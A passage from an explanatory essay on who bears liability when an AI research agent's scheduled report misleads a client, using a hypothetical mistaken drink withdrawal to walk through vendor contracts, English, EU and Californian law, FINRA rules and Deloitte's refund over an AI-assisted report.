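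The delivery log and the read receipt already prove that she knew about the warning, so leaving out the entry to avoid creating that proof would not protect her. Without the entry, the records show only that she opened the message and did nothing. Most entries can be a single line. At two minutes each, forty entries take 80 minutes a month, and they give the company the evidence it needs to fix the threshold.

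The company must also decide how long to keep reports. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, including electronic messages. If it fails to take reasonable steps and the messages are lost for good, a federal court can order measures to repair the harm. The harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to presume that the lost messages were unfavourable, require proof that the company meant to deprive its opponent of them. Until it has reason to expect a lawsuit, a company can generally delete old reports on a fixed schedule unless another rule requires it to keep them. The drinks company could, for example, delete routine reports after two years and suspend all deletion as soon as it hears of a serious injury.

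The version numbers and access logs that the company needs for withdrawals are also evidence, so it should keep them with each report, along with the brief and threshold in force that day. Some of these records will be on the vendor's servers, so the contract should let the company suspend deletion there. Copying a lawyer into every Monday report won't keep the reports out of court, because American legal privilege protects requests for legal advice, not routine business reports.

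## How responsibility is divided between vendor and client

Suppose nobody had noticed that 12 accounts posted 210 of the 240 complaints about the elderflower drink. On Friday morning the drinks company withdraws the drink from every shop in Poland. A week later a laboratory finds nothing wrong with the bottles, and someone finally reads the posts. The withdrawal has cost the company £240,000 in stock, transport and destruction, and £260,000 in lost profit. The head of communications wants the vendor, which charges £60,000 a year for the agent, to cover the loss.

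Who caused the error, who could have prevented it, and who has to pay are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. The owners of the 12 accounts did most to cause it, but the company is unlikely to find them, let alone collect £500,000 from them. The vendor could have prevented it for all its clients by making the agent group posts by account, and the Polish manager could have prevented it by spending half an hour checking the posts. Who has to pay depends mainly on the contract.

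### Who controls what

| Part of the system | Who controls it | How it could have contributed to the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Vendor | It turns "240 complaints" into "240 customers" |
| Data | Vendor | The store doesn't include the age of each account |
| Defaults | Vendor | Repeated posts from one account count separately |
| Logs | Vendor | Nobody can find out why the agent predicted national coverage |
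| Brief | Client | It asks for the number of complaints, not of people complaining |
| Threshold | Client | A few busy accounts can reach 200 |
| Review | Client | Nobody opens the posts |
| Use | Client | The company withdraws the drink before testing a bottle |

In practice, control overlaps. Many vendors rent the model from another company and buy posts from social media platforms, so a fault may start with a firm the client has never dealt with. The client sets the threshold, but the vendor influenced that choice if the client chose 200 because the vendor's launch post mentioned it.

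If something goes wrong, the client needs logs showing what the agent read and how it counted to prove that the vendor was careless. Under Pulsar's *UK Terms and Conditions*, Pulsar deletes the posts it has collected for a client after two years unless the two agree otherwise. In England a client generally has six years to sue for breach of contract, so the evidence could disappear four years before the deadline.

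### Three contracts

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, expects contracts to be the main way companies in an AI supply chain divide liability, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The taskforce's statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026), is not binding, but lawyers have paid close attention to it because English courts have decided few cases about harm from AI.

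Pulsar's terms can be compared with Elicit's *Terms of Service for Authorized Users* (2025) and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. Elicit's terms apply to people who use Elicit through an organisation's account, and Anthropic's apply to businesses that use its models, including those that build products on them.

| | Pulsar | Elicit | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No warranty; software comes "as is" | No promise that output is accurate, complete or appropriate | No warranty; outputs come "as is" |
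| Duty to check | None in the clauses on accuracy and liability | None stated | Customer must check factual claims and tell its own users to do so |
| Limit on liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Excluded losses | Indirect losses, lost profits, goodwill | Indirect losses, lost profits | Indirect losses, lost profits, goodwill |

The trade publication Reworked reports that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google also disclaim accuracy and typically limit damages to a year's fees.

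The duty to check varies more. A vendor that builds its agent on Anthropic's models under these terms must warn the drinks company to check a report's factual claims before relying on them. The *Master Services Agreement* of Cognition, which makes coding agents, also makes the customer responsible for review, and it disclaims all liability for what happens if the customer accepts the output or fails to review it.

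Elicit wrote its terms a year before it introduced Routines, and they fit scheduled work awkwardly. They define output as results based on what the user enters "in the form of a query", so a scheduled update is output only if the stored instruction counts as a query. A court would probably accept that it does, but if it didn't, the disclaimer of accuracy might not cover the update. The liability limit is also odd because it depends on the fees the user has paid, and an employee whose employer pays may have paid nothing. If the employer's own agreement with Elicit sets a different limit, that limit applies.

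Under a contract like Pulsar's, the drinks company can't recover its £260,000 of lost profit. It can recover at most £60,000 of its other £240,000 of losses, and only if it proves that the vendor broke an obligation, which is hard when the vendor never promised accuracy.

The drinks company might challenge the limit under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. A business that limits its liability to a client in its standard terms generally has to show under this Act that the limit is reasonable. English courts usually hold commercial companies to what they signed, partly because they could have negotiated or chosen another supplier. The drinks company could reply that other suppliers have the same limit.

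### "Give Saga a job. Walk away."

Pulsar advertises Saga as producing "research to the standard you and your teams hold yourselves up to" and ends its launch post with the advice to give Saga a job and walk away. In its contract, however, Pulsar doesn't warrant that anything derived from its software is accurate, complete or current. Clients therefore have good reason to check Saga's reports, but they wouldn't know it from the advertising alone.

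To win damages over an advertisement, a client generally has to show that the advertisement contained a false statement of fact and that this statement led the client to sign. The promise about standards is probably too vague to count as one, and whether it is true depends on how high the client's own standards are. Some of Pulsar's other claims are easier to test, such as the claim that a client's finance department can audit Saga's valuations of media coverage. If the accountants can't trace where a figure came from, the client has evidence that the claim is false.

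Advertising may also affect what the vendor has agreed to do. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* sets out an argument that a company marketing a chatbot as an "intelligent assistant" takes on a duty to provide service comparable to a human secretary's. By the same reasoning, Pulsar takes on something like a researcher's duties when it invites clients to brief Saga "the way you'd brief a researcher". This argument is not settled law, and it is weaker when the client is a business that has signed a clear disclaimer. If the drinks company chose the agent because of a claim on the vendor's website, it should ask the vendor to put the claim in the contract, since a refusal would suggest that the vendor does not fully trust it.

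### Software or a professional service?

Under the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982, a business that supplies a service to another business in England must use reasonable care and skill unless the contract validly provides otherwise. It is therefore in the client's interest for the agent's scheduled reports to count as a service, while the vendor benefits if they count as the output of software supplied "as is".

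Pulsar's terms don't clearly classify Saga as software or research. They define "Software" as four named products, none of which is Saga. They define "Research" as reports that involve Pulsar's professional services team, and they provide for research at regular intervals, which would cover a Monday report written by people. Pulsar probably drafted these definitions before it had the agent, since its *Terms of Service UK* (2025), dated the previous July, opens with the same wording. The distinction matters because the "as is" clause refers to software. If a team wrote the Monday report, the client could argue that the clause didn't apply and that Pulsar owed it reasonable care. The limit of 12 months' fees would apply in either case.

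The argument for treating Saga's reports as a service is that Pulsar sells them as finished work, in competition with analysts who would owe their clients reasonable care. But nobody at Pulsar reads a report before it goes out, and the client chooses the subject and the method. It would be strange to hold Pulsar to an analyst's duty to think about each report when both sides know that no analyst is involved.

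A compromise is to require care in building and running the agent. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the taskforce takes a similar view of false statements by chatbots and suggests looking for carelessness in design, testing and deployment rather than in the output itself. The vendor wouldn't be liable if the agent misread one ambiguous Polish joke, because careful people make such mistakes too. Failing to group complaints by account would be more serious, since any competent social media analyst knows that a few accounts can produce a lot of posts.

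Responsibility is clearer when a human professional passes on the agent's work. If the drinks company hires a public relations agency that uses an AI agent to write the Monday report, the agency still owes the company reasonable care. The taskforce notes that professionals could be negligent if they choose an unsuitable model, don't validate its output, or don't use AI when a competent colleague would have.

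### Careless statements

The contract binds only the vendor and the drinks company, but others can lose money because of a report. A Polish supermarket chain that cleared its shelves after a phone call from the Polish manager has no contract with the vendor, so it would have to sue for negligence. Courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in such cases.

Careless statements are the main exception. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), an advertising agency lost money by trusting a bank's favourable reference about a customer. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided that someone who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to a person who reasonably relies on it, even without a contract. The bank still won because it had given the reference "without responsibility", the phrase from which disclaimers in agents' contracts derive.

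*Caparo v. Dickman* (1990) limited who can claim. A company had bought shares relying on audited accounts that allegedly hid a loss. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed the buyer no duty, because the audit was meant to help shareholders supervise the company's managers, not to help investors choose shares. Liability therefore depends partly on whether the person making a statement knew who would rely on it and for what purpose.

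Many American courts follow a similar rule in section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. A business that carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their business is liable for the financial losses of people who justifiably rely on it. But the business is liable only to the limited group it meant to guide, or knew its customer meant to guide, and only for losses in the kind of transaction it had in mind.

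Under any of these rules, the supermarket chain would have a weak claim against the vendor, which wrote for the drinks company and didn't know about the chain's plans. Its claim against the drinks company could be stronger, depending on what the manager said on the phone. If she said that the drink was making people ill, she made that statement on the company's behalf. The company would be safer if she said that an AI system had reported complaints and nobody had checked them. According to Slaughter and May, the taskforce thinks that someone who merely passes on AI output, presented as such, without any knowledge or belief about it, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy.

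Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* concludes that liability becomes more likely the more a system can do without human input. The taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless nobody could have foreseen that kind of act. According to Freshfields, the taskforce expects careless users and developers of narrowly targeted applications to be liable more often than the companies behind general-purpose models. A vendor selling crisis warnings is therefore more likely to be liable than the company whose model it uses. Running the product week after week may also count against the vendor, since A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that software updates could support the argument that a developer has assumed a duty of care.

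A client can recover less if its own carelessness contributed to the loss, which is known as contributory negligence. The taskforce's examples include users who ignore a system's warnings or fail to step in when errors first appear. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) adds a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing it is dangerous and a safer one exists. A company that had already seen 39 false alarms and withdrew a drink on the fortieth without checking would be in a similar position.

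### Blaming the machine in California

Since 1 January 2026, *California AB 316* (2025) has barred defendants in civil cases who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the alleged harm autonomously. This covers both the vendor, which developed the agent, and the drinks company, which used it.

The law leaves many other defences available, and the law firm Baker Botts describes its prohibition as "narrow but targeted". A defendant can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the harm, that the harm wasn't foreseeable, or that someone else was partly or mainly at fault. The vendor could blame the client's brief, the client could blame the vendor's defaults, and both could blame the 12 accounts.

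AB 316 doesn't create a new right to damages either, so a supermarket that sued would still need an existing claim, such as negligence. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, Californian law already made people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. AB 316 mainly stops defendants from avoiding liability by blaming the software, which can't pay damages.

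### A product with a report inside

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product even when customers only reach it over the internet. Manufacturers remain liable even without fault and cannot exclude this liability by contract. Courts can presume a defect if a company fails to disclose relevant evidence, which gives vendors a reason to keep logs.

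The drinks company can't claim under the directive because only individuals can. They can claim only for death, injury, psychological harm that a doctor has recognised, and damage to property or data, though some property and data used for work are excluded. Financial loss alone doesn't count. The directive covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, so an agent already on sale there may remain under the older rules. It doesn't apply in Great Britain, where Freshfields reports that the taskforce expects strict product liability to matter mainly when AI is part of a physical product. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the product liability rules.

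A person harmed by a report faces another obstacle, because the directive treats software as a product but doesn't treat information as one. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) illustrates how the previous directive treated information. An Austrian newspaper recommended leaving grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when it should have printed minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, since the advice was a service and the paper was only its medium. It left open whether she could claim on other grounds, such as fault.

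A vendor would argue that a report is also information. An injured person could reply that in *Krone* the printing press worked perfectly and a person made the mistake, whereas the agent's software produced the error. Suppose a hospital's agent misreads a table and reports ten times the correct dose of a drug. It seems odd that a patient could claim compensation if the software had set a pump to that dose, but not if a nurse gave it because of the report. Courts will have to decide how far the exception for information goes.

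The directive affects the drinks company mainly as a manufacturer. If the elderflower drink really had made people ill and the agent had missed it, the company would have to compensate them. It couldn't reduce that liability by arguing that the vendor should have warned it. It would then have to try to claim the money back from the vendor, and the contract would limit how much it could recover.

### Providers and deployers

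The EU AI Act gives companies different duties according to their role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system for its work. For the agent that produces the Monday report, the vendor is normally the provider, and the drinks company is the deployer.

These roles can change. If the drinks company made the agent high-risk by rewriting its brief so that it evaluated employees, the Act would treat the company as the provider and impose the provider's heavier duties on it.

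The Act regulates conduct but doesn't set out who must compensate whom. Mishcon de Reya note that the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make some claims easier, but then dropped it.

Under the Act, a deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about a matter of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. The deployer doesn't have to do so if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The rule doesn't apply to the Monday report, which stays inside the company, but it probably covers a press statement about a possible illness outbreak. If the head of communications reviews the agent's draft of that statement and the company takes editorial responsibility for it, the company can publish it without a label.

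The Act doesn't specify how thorough the review must be. A company could have someone glance at each statement to avoid the label, but it would then be publicly responsible for text that nobody had really checked. Review can also increase legal risk in England. If a statement falsely accused a rival of inventing the complaints, the rival could sue for defamation. Mishcon de Reya report that the taskforce thinks a company is more likely to count as a publisher if it manually reviewed the AI's output first. Skipping the review would be a poor defence, though, because deliberately using AI to publish statements in the course of business also makes a company more likely to count as a publisher.

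### Firms that outsource their research

Financial regulators hold that a firm using outside tools remains responsible for the tasks it outsources. FINRA's 2026 oversight report for American broker-dealers has a new section on generative AI and also covers the risks of relying on vendors (FINRA, 2025). In the FINRA podcast *Vendor Vigilance*, FINRA official Greg Ruppert explains that firms have to give up direct control over functions they outsource but "maintain their responsibility".

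A broker-dealer can't answer a regulator's question about a misleading research report by forwarding it to the vendor. ACA Group's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* says that a firm's supervisory system has to cover all its outsourced activities, and recommends investigating vendors before and after signing. For AI, Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes formal review and approval that draws on business and technical expertise. AltsWire's *New FINRA Report Warns of Gen AI, Cyber Fraud and Vendor Risk* reports that FINRA warns general-purpose agents may lack the knowledge for complex work in a particular industry.

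The rule protects investors well, because they know which firm they dealt with and don't have to find out whose model wrote the text. It also gives the firm a reason to choose its vendors carefully. But it doesn't settle how the firm and the vendor should divide the cost, and FINRA supervises only the firm. If the vendor's contract limits damages to a year's fees, the firm bears most of a risk it may be unable to inspect.

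### A refund from Deloitte

In one prominent case, the seller of a finished report did pay. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review a computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The department published the 237-page report in July 2025. The report cited academic papers that didn't exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

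Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, found the errors. He noticed that the report credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at his university, with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The *Australian Financial Review* reported the problem in late August. Deloitte's revised version removed the false references and disclosed the use of a generative AI system, Azure OpenAI. Deloitte maintained that the changes didn't affect the report's findings or recommendations.

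CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded the last instalment of the contract, just over A$97,000 or about 22% of its original value. Senator Barbara Pocock argued that Deloitte should return the whole fee. In a letter of apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

Deloitte was both the vendor of a report to the government and a client of the company that supplied the AI. It didn't blame the AI supplier in its letter, and it would have had trouble doing so, because the government had paid for Deloitte's judgement. The department had itself missed the errors before publishing the report, but it still got money back.

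The case is a limited guide to what the drinks company could expect. The parties settled it without a court ruling, and the refund covered part of the price, not losses from relying on the report. Deloitte had a reputation to protect and a government customer to keep. It had also sold a single report from a team of consultants, so it couldn't argue that it had only supplied software. If the drinks company got back the same 22% of its annual fee, it would receive £13,200 towards a loss of £500,000.

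### Who should answer for a wrong report?

The law leaves much of the division of responsibility to the contract, so the vendor and client must decide what is fair. One view is that the last person to review the report should be responsible for it, because she saw it before anyone used it, knows the market, and could easily have stopped it. Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor, told CFO Dive that accounting firms should review AI output as though an intern had prepared it, and nobody would expect an intern to be responsible for a report that a partner had signed.

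But an intern doesn't write 12 reports a week, and checking that many in full would take 24 hours. Even people who knew they were looking for errors accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers. If the reviewer takes the blame for mistakes she had no realistic chance of catching, her managers and the vendor have less reason to give her more time or a better report. English law also generally holds an employer liable for its employees' carelessness at work, so in practice the company would pay for her mistakes, though she might lose her job.

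A second view puts responsibility on whoever has control, which suits a fault in the vendor's default settings. Suppose the vendor could group posts by account for a one-off £50,000, while 500 clients would each have to spend £1,000 to write and test the same rule in their briefs. The vendor's fix would cost a tenth as much in total, and the vendor would make it sooner if it had to pay for the consequences of not doing so. The taskforce's link between autonomy and developers' liability follows similar logic, because a client has less control over an agent that decides more for itself.

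Assigning responsibility by control is difficult because more than one party can have control. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the taskforce's statement, stressed that in the real world there is always a user who "has decided to deploy AI for the purpose", the Law Gazette reported. The drinks company chose to buy an agent, wrote the brief and withdrew the drink. Vendors could also exploit the rule by adding many settings that few clients understand, so that they can attribute every error to a setting the client controlled.

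The remaining option is to share liability according to fault. English courts already do this through contributory negligence, and AB 316 expressly lets defendants present evidence of other people's fault. Shared liability also fits the way these errors happen. The elderflower warning misled the company because the agent didn't group the posts and nobody opened them. Doing either would probably have prevented the error.

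Sharing losses, however, can discourage the vendor from preventing them. If the vendor always bore 30% of any loss, a £40,000 safeguard that prevented £100,000 of losses would save it only £30,000, so it wouldn't buy the safeguard, even though everyone together would be better off. Basing the shares on fault reduces this problem, because a vendor that installs the safeguard bears a smaller share. But establishing fault from logs and expert evidence could easily cost more than a £60,000 claim is worth.

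Sharing responsibility by fault still seems the fairest of the three approaches between two businesses. Control is good evidence of fault, and so is a failure to review if the reviewer had enough time. The regulators' approach is better for outsiders, such as investors or injured people, who should be able to claim from the company they dealt with and leave it to pursue the vendor.

### Dividing the elderflower loss

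If responsibility falls on the side that did the last review, the drinks company bears the whole £500,000 loss. If each side is responsible for what it controlled, the vendor is responsible for how the agent counted and the company for the withdrawal, which caused most of the loss. Dividing the loss by fault requires a closer look at what the agent wrote.

Suppose it reported "240 complaints". That was accurate, and the company wrongly assumed that they came from 240 people. The vendor is still partly to blame for an agent that didn't mention the 12 accounts, but the company had from Thursday afternoon to Friday morning to read the posts. A share of 30% for the vendor might be fair. If the agent wrote "240 customers", it gave the company false information on the point that mattered most, and 70% would be more reasonable. These percentages are only rough judgements, but they show what the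 contract does to them:

| Wording of the warning | Vendor's share | Share of the full £500,000 | Share without lost profit | Share after the limit of one year's fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "240 complaints" | 30% | £150,000 | £72,000 | £60,000 |
| "240 customers" | 70% | £350,000 | £168,000 | £60,000 |

The company recovers at most 12% of its loss in either case, so there is little point in arguing about the percentages. Even with the limit, the vendor has reason to avoid mistakes, because a bad default can mislead many clients at once, and 100 such claims would cost it £6 million.

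The company could ask for a higher liability limit, but the vendor would probably charge more for it. If a mistaken withdrawal happened once every five years and the vendor owed £150,000 each time, the vendor would have to add £30,000 a year to a £60,000 subscription to break even. A guarantee that every report is accurate would cost even more, if any vendor would offer one.

It makes more sense to ask for promises the vendor can keep. The vendor could agree to count accounts as well as posts, keep its logs for six years and tell clients about known faults within a day, with a higher limit on its liability if it breaks any of these promises. Such promises have another advantage in England, where a court generally can't reduce damages for the client's own carelessness if the contract promised a particular result rather than just reasonable care.

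The company's part takes less work. It can require someone to read a sample of the posts and count the accounts behind them before it withdraws any drink. If the posts allege illness, it can ask shops to stop selling the drink during the half hour this check takes, since food safety law may not let the company wait.
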